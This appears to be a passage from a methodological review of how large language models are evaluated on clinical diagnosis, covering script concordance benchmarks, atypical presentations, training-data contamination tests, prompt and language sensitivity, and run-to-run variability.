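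*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) makes a similar comparison with images. It tested models that accept images on 100 pictures of typical anatomy and 100 of atypical anatomy, such as an extra finger. The models did much worse on the atypical pictures, the gap persisted over five runs, and more reasoning did not improve performance on those pictures. Image quality was comparable in the two groups, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. However, counting fingers is a very different task from diagnosing a heart attack, so the result is at most a reason to run the same kind of test with text.

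### Script concordance tests

A matched pair shows that a model fails but not which finding misled it. Script concordance testing, an older method from medical education, examines one finding at a time. The test-taker reads a short case and a proposed diagnosis, then gets a new piece of information and rates its effect on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For the 78-year-old woman, the proposed diagnosis might be a heart attack and the new information that she has had no chest pain. The rating is in effect a rough likelihood ratio. A test-taker who answers −2 is treating the absence of pain as almost ruling out a heart attack, and is likely to miss atypical ones.

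These questions have no confirmed answer, so a panel of experts supplies the standard. The usual rule gives full credit for the panel's most popular answer and partial credit for the others:

credit = panelists who chose this answer / panelists who chose the most popular answer.

If six of ten experts choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points. The panelists would average 0.77 on this question. A score of 68% therefore doesn't mean a test-taker got a third of the questions wrong.

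McCoy and colleagues built SCT-Bench, a set of 750 such questions from ten international datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They tested ten models and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who are fully trained. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists these scores:

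| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several component tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They also chose the ends of the scale too often, especially the models trained to reason at length. About 30% of the questions contained red herrings, new facts that should not change the diagnosis. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated these as significant about 90% of the time. University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) adds that some improvements meant to help models reason have made their overconfidence worse. But the best model, o3, is itself a reasoning model, so the effects of these improvements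 can't be only harmful.

Red herrings mislead models, possibly because models trained on thousands of tidy exam questions have learned to treat every new fact as relevant.

### Is an expert panel the right standard?

The answer a panel prefers is an opinion, and another panel may prefer a different one. *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored the same 985 students against three panels of 20. Their median score was 69.1 with a panel of residents, 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with experienced physicians. Changing the panel moved the median by almost four points, about the same as the gap between o3 and GPT-4o. This is less of a problem for comparisons than for absolute scores, because a change of panel affects everyone who takes the test, and the students' scores agreed well across panels.

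Differences in how the scale is used matter more when models are compared with doctors. The panelists are doctors, and other doctors may share their habits as well as their knowledge, including how far from zero they go to mark a moderate change of mind. A model could hold the same opinion but mark it as −2. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* describes the five-point scale as a source of misunderstanding even among experts and cites a recommendation to use three points. Rescoring SCT-Bench on three points would show how much of the models' overconfidence comes from how they use the scale. Models that move from zero on a red herring would still be wrong, because the new information should not change their opinion.

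*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the format to newer models and real emergency patients. Physicians wrote 787 questions about 194 cases, in which the model reassesses several competing diagnoses as evidence is added. Two emergency physicians answered independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, which supports the objection that a single "right" rating often doesn't exist. Their rankings of the diagnoses at the end of each case were closer, with a correlation of 0.77. The best model on this measure, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.63 with the agreed ranking. This was lower than the correlation between the two physicians, though their shared training gave them an advantage.

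Not all of the newer models overreact. Across the same questions, GPT-5.2 moved a diagnosis up or down 354 times, compared with 737 times for Claude 4.5 Thinking. Extra reasoning did not significantly improve GPT-5.2's updates.

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) avoided panels by editing the records of intensive-care patients. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, then added new breathing measurements and asked again. Much worse measurements raised the estimate by 45 percentage points on average, while matched improvements lowered it by only 26. Neutral facts did not change it, unlike the red herrings in SCT-Bench. With the same evidence, the model's answer was 26 points higher when it was shown an earlier estimate of 90% instead of 10%. A model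 that starts from "viral illness, low risk" may therefore stay too close to that judgment when later findings point to an atypical heart attack.

This experiment shows what moved the model's estimates, but not how a competent system would update its estimates, because Qwen3-8B could barely predict ventilation in the first place. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.545, and guessing gives 0.5.

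### Older patients and other subgroups

Atypical presentations are more common in some groups of patients than in others. Harada and colleagues include a study of 434,877 Americans with heart attacks, in which patients without chest pain had a mean age of 74, compared with 67 for those with chest pain. Women made up 49% of the patients without chest pain and 38% of those with it. Doctors were also less likely to diagnose a heart attack on admission when patients had no chest pain.

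A model that handles atypical cases badly will therefore fail some groups more often, even if it ignores age and sex. Suppose it recognizes 90% of typical heart attacks and 40% of atypical ones. In a test set with 180 typical and 20 atypical cases, it scores 85%. If half of the cases among older patients are atypical, it recognizes only 65% of heart attacks in that group, which the overall score does not show. As Wei Xing pointed out to the Science Media Centre, Brodeur and colleagues' emergency-department experiment did not analyze whether errors clustered in elderly patients, non-English speakers or people with atypical presentations.

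Direct evidence on older patients is sparse. Alpay, Avci and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT-4o in delirium recognition*, removed every explicit mention of delirium, a sudden state of confusion, from 20 published geriatric cases. GPT-4o identified it in 70% of them, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85%. Models don't always do worse with older people. In *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations*, which tested health advice rather than diagnosis, GPT-4o scored 0.78 for the geriatric group and 0.67 for the young. However, the older group's questions concerned common heart, muscle and joint diseases, while the younger groups' questions involved less common hormonal ones. If the diseases aren't matched, a comparison between age groups can hide a real weakness or suggest one that doesn't exist.

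Matched pairs within each age group would avoid this, but they require large samples. Suppose 25 of the 100 pairs above concerned people over 75, and the model solved five of them only in the typical version and one only in the atypical version. The difference would be 16 points, but the exact test would give P ≈ 0.22. That is too weak to establish a gap, even though the gap could be larger than the one in the full sample. Researchers who want results for older patients need to plan for this before collecting cases and write enough pairs for that group alone.

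## Data contamination and how to test for it

Suppose a journal publishes the breathless man's case in 2022, and researchers later give it to a model whose training text runs to late 2023. If the model answers "transthyretin amyloidosis", it may have worked out the diagnosis or seen the case in training. The researchers can rarely check, because the companies behind the leading models keep their training data secret. They have to rely on indirect tests, and each of the usual ones can miss contamination or falsely suggest it.

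### How the answer reaches the model

The most obvious source of contamination is the text of the case itself. The NEJM keeps its conferences behind a paywall, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. Bokov and colleagues took their 300 conferences, published between 2015 and 2023, from a public dataset that mirrors the supplementary files of an earlier study. They had to strip out earlier models' answers and the grades given to them. Training on this dataset could have exposed a model to both the cases and the graded answers, despite the paywall. Bokov and colleagues call 190 of the cases "held-out" because they did not use them to calibrate their judge, but the models may well have seen them in training.

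A model can also learn a published case's diagnosis from texts other than the case report. An abstract, a news story or a letter to the editor may link a 74-year-old man with carpal tunnel surgery and thick heart walls to amyloidosis in two sentences. These texts are often free to read when the full report isn't. A model that has learned from one of them might name the disease even if it can't reproduce a line of the case report.

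Close copies of test items are a third route to contamination. The same patient may appear in two reports, or a question bank may reuse an exam question with a different age. Even within MedBullets, a set of 303 board-preparation questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal found ten pairs with identical case descriptions. With close copies, contamination is hard to separate from legitimate learning, such as when a doctor recognizes amyloidosis because she has read about similar patients. What a model has learned is a problem when it helps with the test item but not with the next patient.

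The last route to contamination is search during the test. Dr. CaBot, the program that writes conference discussions, searches a database of 1.6 million abstracts. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, a later version of their conference study, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) report that this database contained some NEJM cases, which they excluded by article identifier. This removes the article but not a review or letter that discusses the same patient. Search also makes the publication date irrelevant, since the model can find recent cases as easily as older ones. The simplest protection is to turn search off. If search is part of the product under test, researchers can save the pages the model opens and check them for the case.

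The effect on a score depends on how hard the test is. If a model would solve a share s of the cases unaided and remembers the answers to a share m, and if the remembered cases are no easier or harder than the rest, then

score = s + m(1 − s).

Remembering a case raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have got the case wrong. With m at 20%, a model that would score 75% without contamination scores 80%, while one that would score 25% scores 40%. Contamination therefore inflates scores most on difficult tests, which researchers use when easier ones no longer separate the best models. It can also reverse a ranking if one developer's training data included more of the cases than another's.

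### Before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have learned a case in training if the case first appeared after the training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If memorization is inflating the model's score, its accuracy should be lower on these cases than on earlier ones.

Brodeur and colleagues ran this comparison on the 143 NEJM conferences they gave to o1-preview. The cases date from 2021 to September 2024, and the model's pretraining, the main stage of its training, ended in October 2023. The model listed the right disease in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, with P = 0.59. Only one split of the 143 cases fits these percentages and the overall 78.3% closely:

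| Publication date | Cases | Right disease on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 109 | 87 | 79.8% |
| After the cutoff | 34 | 25 | 73.5% |

A chi-squared test on these counts, with the usual correction for small samples, also reproduces the P value. The counts are consistent with the dates as well, since 11 of the 45 months fall after the cutoff and 11/45 of 143 is about 35.

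The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = 6.3 ± 16.6 points,

or about −10 to +23 points. The result is compatible with no contamination at all, and equally with a model that does 20 points better on cases it could have seen. Brodeur and colleagues word their finding correctly when they say that they "did not find evidence of a significant difference".

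A comparison of this size had little chance of detecting a drop in accuracy after the cutoff. If the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, the test would give a significant result at most a quarter of the time. The fall would have to be about 25 points for an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a 10-point fall equally reliably would take about 290 cases on each side of the cutoff. The journal publishes about 38 suitable conferences a year, so collecting enough cases after the cutoff would take nearly eight years, too long for a result about o1-preview to be useful.

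A model may also have remembered many cases even when the difference in accuracy is small. Suppose that memory accounts for the whole 6.3 points and that the model solves 73.5% of cases without it. By the formula above, it would have remembered the answers to about 24% of the earlier cases, most of which it would have solved anyway.

The lack of a significant difference makes a very large contamination effect unlikely, but the test would miss a 10-point effect three times out of four, so it provides little evidence about whether there is one. Gustavo Carneiro therefore goes too far in telling the Science Media Centre that the result makes contamination "unlikely", although he acknowledges that it can't be ruled out completely. He is right that the remedy is a prospective study, in which the model answers before anyone has made the diagnosis, so the diagnosis can't be in its training data.

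Even in a large sample, the two groups of cases may differ in difficulty. The later conferences may have been harder, which would look like contamination, or easier, which would hide it. They may also involve drugs or diseases that were new when the journal published them, and a model would do worse on those even if it had memorized none of the test cases. Doctors who work through both groups can serve as a control. If their accuracy also drops by six points on the later cases, difficulty is probably the reason. A second model with a later cutoff would also work as a control, since it could have seen both groups.

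The cutoff also doesn't cleanly separate cases the model has seen from cases it hasn't. Developers continue to train a model after pretraining, sometimes on newer text. And a case from September 2023 had only a few weeks to be copied and discussed online before o1-preview's pretraining ended. Both problems tend to make the cases from before and after the cutoff more alike, which shrinks any real difference between them.

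Buckley and colleagues made the same comparison for the models they tested and found similar performance on newer cases, which they say reduces concerns about leakage. Their 377 conferences run from January 2015 to February 2025, and they give o3's cutoff as May 31, 2024. If the conferences were published at a steady rate, about 28 came after that date. An accuracy of 84% on 28 cases has a margin of error of about 14 points, so this comparison is no more sensitive than the one for o1-preview.

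### SDBench's 56 held-out cases

In the SDBench benchmark, the model has to request the patient's findings. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent of its 304 cases, which date from 2024 and 2025, and did not run any version of their system on them until they had settled its design. This guards against developers tuning their prompts to the test cases, which is a separate problem from contamination. They also chose the newest cases to check for memorization, and they conclude that it does not explain their results.

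The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 newer cases than on the full set. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, so this result is more reassuring than o1-preview's 6-point drop. Contamination could still have had a moderate effect, because 56 cases give a margin of error of about 10 points at 80% accuracy, and the newer cases may have been easier.

Not all 56 cases were new to the models. According to the main text, only the majority appeared after the cutoffs, and this is more accurate than a figure caption that describes the cases as "provably outside the training corpora". If the cases are spread evenly from January 2024 to May 2025, about 40 came after the cutoff that Buckley and colleagues give for o3. The number differs for the benchmark's other models because each has its own cutoff.

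If a system based on o3 solved 45 of the 56 cases (80%) and, in the worst case, remembered the answers to all 16 of the older ones, it would still have solved 29 of the other 40 (about 72%). The doctors averaged 20% on the same 56 cases, so contamination through training data can't explain a gap this large, though the gap may have other causes. Contamination could easily explain a five-point difference between two models, however.

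SDBench could also provide a more sensitive check. In one setting, the system has to name the disease from the opening two or three sentences, without asking any questions. Few cases can be solved from so little information, so memorization would raise the score more. A model that would score 10% without memorization would score about 32% if it had memorized 24% of the cases. The same amount of memorization would add only six points to a score of 73.5%. Comparing these instant answers on cases from before and after the cutoff would reveal contamination much more readily than comparing final diagnoses, provided that the opening sentences are enough for the model to recall the case.

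o3's success rate of 27% after the first event in a conference case already offers a hint of this kind. The model cannot have recognized many more than a quarter of the cases from their opening, and it may have recognized none, because some diseases are reasonable guesses at that stage. GPT-4o, a weaker model, managed 24%.

### Asking the model to complete the text

Researchers can also test for memorization directly by giving the model the beginning of a case, asking it to continue, and measuring how closely the continuation matches the original. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark built from published case reports, researchers gave models the title and first sentence of each report and asked for the second. The models' sentences bore little resemblance to the originals. The models also failed to name the journal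 from the title or to list the authors, and they often invented references. The researchers conclude that direct memorization is unlikely, even though the reports were published before the models' training cutoffs.

A raw similarity score is hard to interpret because medical writing is full of stock phrases, so a model can partly match a report it has never seen. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark built from the widely copied MIMIC hospital records, therefore included a control. The researchers cut radiology reports off in the middle of the findings, asked models to continue them, and compared each continuation with both the real ending and a randomly chosen report. Two proprietary models reproduced a small fraction of the ten-token sequences in the real endings (tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes) and none from the random reports. The longest match was twelve tokens,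 which could still be a standard phrase. The researchers reasonably conclude that the result doesn't establish memorization but doesn't rule out earlier exposure either.

A probe also needs a test on text that the model has certainly seen. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) included a comparison of this kind in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They truncated 20 cases from the NEJM's Image Challenge at five points each and asked GPT-4 to continue the text. The continuations had an average BLEU score of 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures shared word sequences. The average was 0.048 for medical passages from Wikipedia, which GPT-4 had very probably seen in training. Both scores are close to zero, although the researchers stress that the second is eight times higher. Since the probe hardly registers even the Wikipedia passages,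 its failure to detect the Image Challenge cases proves little. The cases also had a median length of only about 55 words, which left little text to reproduce.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed twelve models only the answer options of 2,576 exam questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. The best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time, and the weakest 9% of the time. The models were also more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points when they answered with the options shown and 14.5 points when they answered without them.

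The researchers' follow-up tests suggest an explanation for this other than contamination. A question whose options point to an obvious topic is easy to reconstruct and may also be easy to answer. Given the options "transthyretin amyloidosis", "hypertensive heart disease" and "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy", most cardiologists could guess that the question describes a patient with thick heart walls. Another model rated 120 successful reconstructions in two runs. Both runs classified 107 as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found any that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly (odds ratio 1.07, P = 0.43).

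They also gave every model the first half of each of 180 questions. In one version of the prompt they named the dataset and asked for the exact ending, and in the other they asked only for the rest of an exam question. Naming the dataset should help a model that remembers it, but the average overlap with the true ending was nearly the same for both prompts (22.4 and 22.3 out of 100). Near-verbatim endings were rare with both, appearing 10 and 4 times in 2,160 attempts per prompt.

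These results suggest that models don't recite exam questions from memory, but they don't show that the questions are absent from the training data. The models have very probably seen them, because the benchmarks are public and many websites carry copies. If so, exposure must often leave no trace that a completion probe can find, so a negative result for a set of case reports is weak evidence that the model has never seen them.

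A better test is to ask the model for a detail it could not work out. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe an earlier study in which researchers hid one wrong answer option in questions from MMLU, a general collection of exam questions, and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. GPT-4 supplied the exact wording 57% of the time. Knowing the subject does little to help a model guess which wrong answer an examiner chose, so an exact match is much stronger evidence of memorization than a plausible reconstruction. Case reports have no answer options, but researchers could hide one of their many arbitrary numbers instead. For example, one SDBench case opens with a man in Argentina whose hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) was 56.9%. A model that could fill in that figure would almost certainly have been trained on the case.

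Even this probe could miss a model that learned the diagnosis from an abstract or commentary. *EarlyDx* notes that no test based only on a model's output can rule out exposure that shaped its behavior without leaving verbatim memories. The paper therefore also examines which diagnoses the models got right. A model that remembered these patients should be able to supply diagnoses that the record never states, but the models did very badly on those. This kind of argument is useful because it doesn't depend on wording, although a model could still remember some patients and not others.

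### Altering the details

Another check is to change the case and see whether the answer changes. Small changes, such as a slightly different age, a different order of events or a paraphrase, should make no difference to a model that reasons from the findings. If accuracy falls, the model may have depended on the original wording. But steady accuracy doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that has memorized the gist of the case will still recognize it when it is reworded.

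Editing a case so that its correct diagnosis changes is a stricter test. An editor could give the breathless man twenty years of untreated high blood pressure, remove the wrist operations and replace the weak electrical signal on his ECG with a strong one. The best answer would then be heart disease from high blood pressure. A model that still answers "amyloidosis" may have memorized the published case.

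The model may also be making an ordinary mistake, since thick heart walls suggest amyloidosis to anyone who has read many teaching cases. Researchers can distinguish memory from ordinary error by altering cases from after the cutoff in the same way. Suppose a model gives the original diagnosis for 15 of 100 altered older cases and 12 of 100 altered newer ones. The difference is small, so most of the outdated answers are probably errors of judgment. If the model instead gave the original diagnosis for 40 of the older cases and 12 of the newer ones, memory would be the more likely explanation. The method is laborious because clinicians have to confirm that every altered case is medically possible and that the new diagnosis is the best one.

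Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend rewriting questions as a remedy for contamination as well as a test for it. Before releasing a benchmark, its developers would ask several models to reconstruct each question from its options, then reword the questions that several of them can reconstruct and have clinicians check the new versions. The screening takes little effort, but by their own evidence it would mostly flag questions with obvious topics rather than leaked ones. Rewording those questions is harmless but won't reduce contamination much.

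### Unpublished and newly written cases

A model is unlikely to have seen a case that nobody has published. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview six vignettes from a 1994 evaluation of diagnostic software, which researchers have kept unpublished so that nobody can memorize them. The model's median score was 97% of the available points, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources in an earlier trial. This high score makes it hard to argue that the model diagnoses mainly by remembering cases.

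Six cases are too few to show much more than that. The estimated lead over those doctors was 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to 41. Comparing the 97% score with the 78.3% on the conferences doesn't measure contamination either, because the cases and the marking are different. The vignettes are also harder to keep secret than they were in 1994. The researchers ran o1-preview through OpenAI's servers, so the vignettes now stay out of training data only if the company keeps them out.

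Private test material can also contain the answer. Buckley and colleagues tested CaBot on letters to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, which should not be in any model's training data, but some of the letters mentioned the diagnosis, presumably as one of the referring doctor's suspicions. In a subset of 26 letters that did not mention it, CaBot named the disease or gene for eight patients (31%), compared with 46 of 72 (64%) in the main test. If those 26 are among the 72, CaBot was right for 38 of the other 46 (83%). The 31% figure is the relevant one for judging whether CaBot can suggest a disease that the doctors have not thought of. Researchers who use private hospital records also have to check for this kind of leak.

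Newly written cases avoid both problems if they are written carefully, but once a benchmark is public, the next generation of models may train on it. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore propose refreshing benchmarks regularly, with a private set of questions, dated releases of new ones, and separate scores for questions newer than a model's cutoff. Changing the questions makes scores harder to compare across years. If a 2027 model scores five points higher on the 2027 questions than a 2026 model did on the 2026 questions, the newer questions may be easier. Developers can run both models on the same new questions, as long as the old model is still available.

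### Do frequent errors rule out memorization?

Some researchers think contamination matters little. Spitzer and colleagues, who studied whether GPT-4's explanations help radiologists, accept that its training data may have included some of their 20 cases, but argue that the model's frequent errors suggest it "did not simply memorize" them.

When asked for a plain diagnosis, GPT-4 was right in 15 of the 20 cases. The five errors show that it didn't answer every case from memory, but it could have answered up to 15 (75%) that way. It could also have worked out all 15. If it remembered eight and worked out seven of the other twelve, its accuracy without memory would be 58% instead of 75%.

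Spitzer and colleagues also cite three papers from 2018 to 2020 for the claim that a small amount of contamination has a minimal effect on a benchmark. Those papers concern general language tasks and much smaller models than today's. The larger problem is that nobody outside the company knows the size of m. A small m does add little to a score by the formula above, but there is no reason to assume that m is small for a test made up entirely of published cases.

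Their third point, that researchers routinely evaluate models on public datasets, is true but says nothing about whether the resulting scores are inflated.

Contamination is less of a concern for the study's main result. Three groups of radiologists received GPT-4's advice on the same 20 cases in different formats, and the group that saw step-by-step reasoning did best. If GPT-4 had memorized some of the answers, that could have improved its advice in every format, so memorization is unlikely to explain why one format beat another. But in the comparison with radiologists who had no AI advice, any memorized answers would have made GPT-4's help look more valuable than it would be for a new patient.

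## Sensitivity to prompts and repeated runs

Suppose two research teams give the breathless man's file to a model of the same name. One gets a list headed by amyloidosis, the other a list headed by heart disease from high blood pressure. Four things could explain the difference:

- Instructions: the teams asked for the diagnosis in different ways.
- Case text: one team presented the findings in another order, in another language or with extra details.
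- Sampling: the model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a different list.
- Version: the developer updated the model between the two tests.

A study that uses one prompt, one wording of each case and one run can't measure how much its score depends on any of them.

### Two prompts for one patient

Suppose the man's file ends with the ultrasound, and the teams use these prompts:

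> Name the single most likely diagnosis.

> List the ten most likely diagnoses in order, including any that would be dangerous to miss.

A prompt for the single most likely diagnosis might produce only "transthyretin amyloidosis", while a prompt for a ranked list might produce the same disease first and a clot in the lungs sixth. The first answer leaves out the clot because the prompt allowed only one diagnosis, not because the model overlooked it. Since the two prompts set different tasks, a difference in their scores is not a sign of instability. A test of sensitivity to wording should compare prompts that set the same task, such as "Name the most likely disease" and "What does this patient most likely have?"

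The prompt also has to match the scoring. If a study asks for one diagnosis but gives credit for mentioning alternatives, its scores partly measure how many unrequested diagnoses a model offers.

### English and French

This mismatch affects the most detailed study of prompting language. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) gave five models 180 vignettes from 16 specialties in French and in English. Physicians wrote the vignettes in French and translated them into English. The general instructions stayed the same, and only the language of the vignette and of the requested answer changed. Two physicians scored every answer on an 18-point scale, with three points for the final diagnosis, one for the differential and 14 for other aspects of the reasoning and its expression.

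| Model | English score minus French score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.91 | 0.66 to 1.17 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.78 | 0.28 to 1.28 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.25 to 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.64 |
| o3 | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.27 |

The four significant gaps amount to 2 to 5% of the scale and come mostly from the reasoning. Only Llama did significantly better in English on the final diagnosis alone, by 0.11 points out of 3. The study is therefore good evidence that language affects how these models explain a case, but weak evidence that it affects whether they get the diagnosis right.

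The differential scores are hard to interpret because the prompt asked for a final diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, but not for a list of alternatives. GPT-4-Turbo earned the point for the differential in 78% of ratings in English and 65% in French. It may have been equally able to produce alternatives in both languages but mentioned them less often in French, in which case asking for a list would narrow the gap. The physicians also agreed little on whether to award this point (average kappa 0.12), and they could not be blinded to the language.

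o3's result is encouraging, but its median score was 18 out of 18 in both languages, so the test had little room to detect a difference. Harder vignettes would show whether the gap has really closed. French is also well represented in training data, and the researchers expect larger gaps for languages that are not.

### Structured instructions

Bokov and colleagues compared two styles of instruction in their test of second opinions. Eight models each wrote reports on the same 190 NEJM cases, once as free text and once under set headings with more detailed guidance on clinical reasoning. The judge model scored the reports from 0 to 3, and seven of the eight models had higher mean scores with the structured instructions.

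The gains were very small: the average change across the eight models was 0.018 points, and the largest gain was 0.064, for GPT-5.6-Sol. If the instructions made no difference, at least seven of the eight models would still move in the same direction about 7% of the time. The gap between the best and worst models was much larger, at 0.46 points with free text and 0.57 with structure, and the models ranked in the same order with both prompts.

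The average also combines changes in opposite directions. Management plan scores rose from 2.44 to 2.74, while differential scores fell from 2.81 to 2.77 and safety scores from 2.24 to 2.13. So the study gives no reason to think that structured instructions improve diagnosis. The instructions also raised the average amount of text processed per case by about a quarter. Because each model wrote only one report per case and format, differences as small as 0.04 could change on a second run.

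### Irrelevant details, order and demographics

Changing the case text while keeping the medical facts is a stricter test than changing the instructions, because the right answer stays the same. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added one irrelevant sentence to each question in a set from MedQA. One question described a drowsy man who smells of alcohol, and in the added sentence his aunt mentions a friend who carries candy for low blood sugar. GPT-4o then chose low blood sugar over intoxication.

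Adding irrelevant sentences about other people or animals lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 17.9%, depending on the model. Sentences that used a medical word in a non-medical sense, such as the zodiac sign Cancer, had almost the same effect. On average, accuracy fell by just under 4% for proprietary models and nearly 11% for general open-source models. Reasoning models such as o3 were among the most robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

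These figures are closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary irrelevant details. The researchers built each distracting sentence from a term in one of the wrong answer options, so it pointed toward a specific mistake. A test-taker used to exam questions with little irrelevant detail also has some reason to treat an odd sentence as a clue. Mentioning the breathless man's bad knee would probably cause fewer errors than mentioning his neighbor's asthma when asthma is an answer option.

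*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) changed the order of findings in 1,050 published cases. Nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families received one finding at a time and chose when to commit to one of ten diagnoses. Reordering the early findings changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Much of this effect comes from the models' freedom to stop early. A model that commits to a diagnosis after five findings has seen different facts in each order, so even a perfect reasoner might give different answers. A fairer comparison uses only pairs in which the model continued until it had enough information to identify the disease in both orders. In those pairs, the outcome differed 6 to 21% of the time for eight of the models (the ninth nearly always stopped too soon to be counted). That is still a lot for identical facts,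 although shuffling can also make the course of an illness harder to follow.

Some of the remaining effect may be general instability. When Feng and colleagues changed only the letters attached to the ten diagnoses, so that option A became option F, outcomes changed in 9.7 to 28.8% of cases. Running the original version twice would give the best baseline, because neither order nor letters could explain a change between those runs.

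*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tested the effect of order on 100 cases. The score was 70.3% when facts appeared in an order chosen with knowledge of the diagnosis and 44.3% when that order was reversed. But the score averages the first six provisional diagnoses, so it is higher for any order that puts the most telling facts first, and the gap doesn't show that the final answer would change. Vishwanath and colleagues cite a more directly relevant earlier study of 2,400 real patients, in which order changed accuracy by up to 18%. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) swapped two blocks of text in notes about children with suspected appendicitis, instead of shuffling every sentence, and the models' predictions were still sensitive to the change.

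Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling the answer options moved the average accuracy of two models by less than one percentage point. If ten answers go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, the average doesn't move, even though 20 diagnoses have changed. Researchers should therefore report how many answers changed, as well as the average accuracy before and after shuffling.

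Demographic changes are harder to interpret because age and sex are often medical evidence. If the breathless man were 24, amyloidosis should rank lower. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) deals with this by using vignettes that clinicians wrote so that sex should not affect the differential, then comparing the lists for male and female versions.

In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the patient's pronouns across three parallel sets of about 23,000 items each. GPT-4.1's explanations had an average similarity above 0.80, but the order of the differential sometimes changed even when the final diagnosis did not. Such a reordering suggests bias only if it is larger than the reordering between two runs with the same pronoun, or if it consistently favors one group.

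Some tests find no instability. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) found that two models gave the same diagnosis for every variant of each of 52 scenarios, though it cautions that consistency is not accuracy. The sample is also small enough that a model that is inconsistent on about 5% of such scenarios could get a perfect result by luck.

### Right once or right every time

A model writes by giving each possible next token a score z and converting the scores into probabilities:

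P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ exp(z_u / T),

where the sum covers all candidate tokens u, and T is a setting called temperature. If two candidates differ in score by 1, the model picks the better one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, it almost always picks the better one. Researchers often set the temperature to 0 so that others can repeat their results. This hides the variation that people will meet if they use the model at a higher setting, and some reasoning models don't allow the change.

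Accuracy alone says nothing about this variation. Suppose model A has an 80% chance of solving any case, while model B always solves the same 80% of cases and never solves the rest. Over five runs they behave very differently:

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Right all five times | 33% | 80% |
| Right at least three times | 94% | 80% |
| Right at least once | 99.97% | 80% |

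Model A is less dependable for someone who asks only once, since the answer may differ on another run. But its mistakes are easier to catch, because a doctor who runs it five times will see the answers disagree and can take the majority answer, which is right in 94% of cases. Running model B repeatedly doesn't help, because its wrong answers are as consistent as its right ones.

Repeated runs don't replace additional cases, either. If pᵢ is the chance of solving case i, the standard error of a score from N cases with R runs each is

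SE = √{[Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / R] / N}.

With 100 cases and one run, the standard error of the score is 4 points for both models. With five runs, it falls to 1.8 points for model A but stays at 4 for model B, whose score depends entirely on which cases the researchers chose. A study that treats five runs of 100 cases as 500 independent cases would report 1.8 points for both models, which is less than half the correct figure for model B.

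In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) distinguish repeatability (agreement between runs of the same prompt) from reproducibility (agreement across different prompts). They ran three models 100 times on each of 608 cases under each of five prompts, which asked for different styles of diagnostic reasoning. Neither property correlated with diagnostic accuracy. The smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, gave answers whose meaning varied least across prompts.

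However, their measure of meaning compares whole responses, and two responses about the breathless man could share most of their content but end with different diagnoses. Counting how often the named diagnosis changes is more useful for a diagnostic test.

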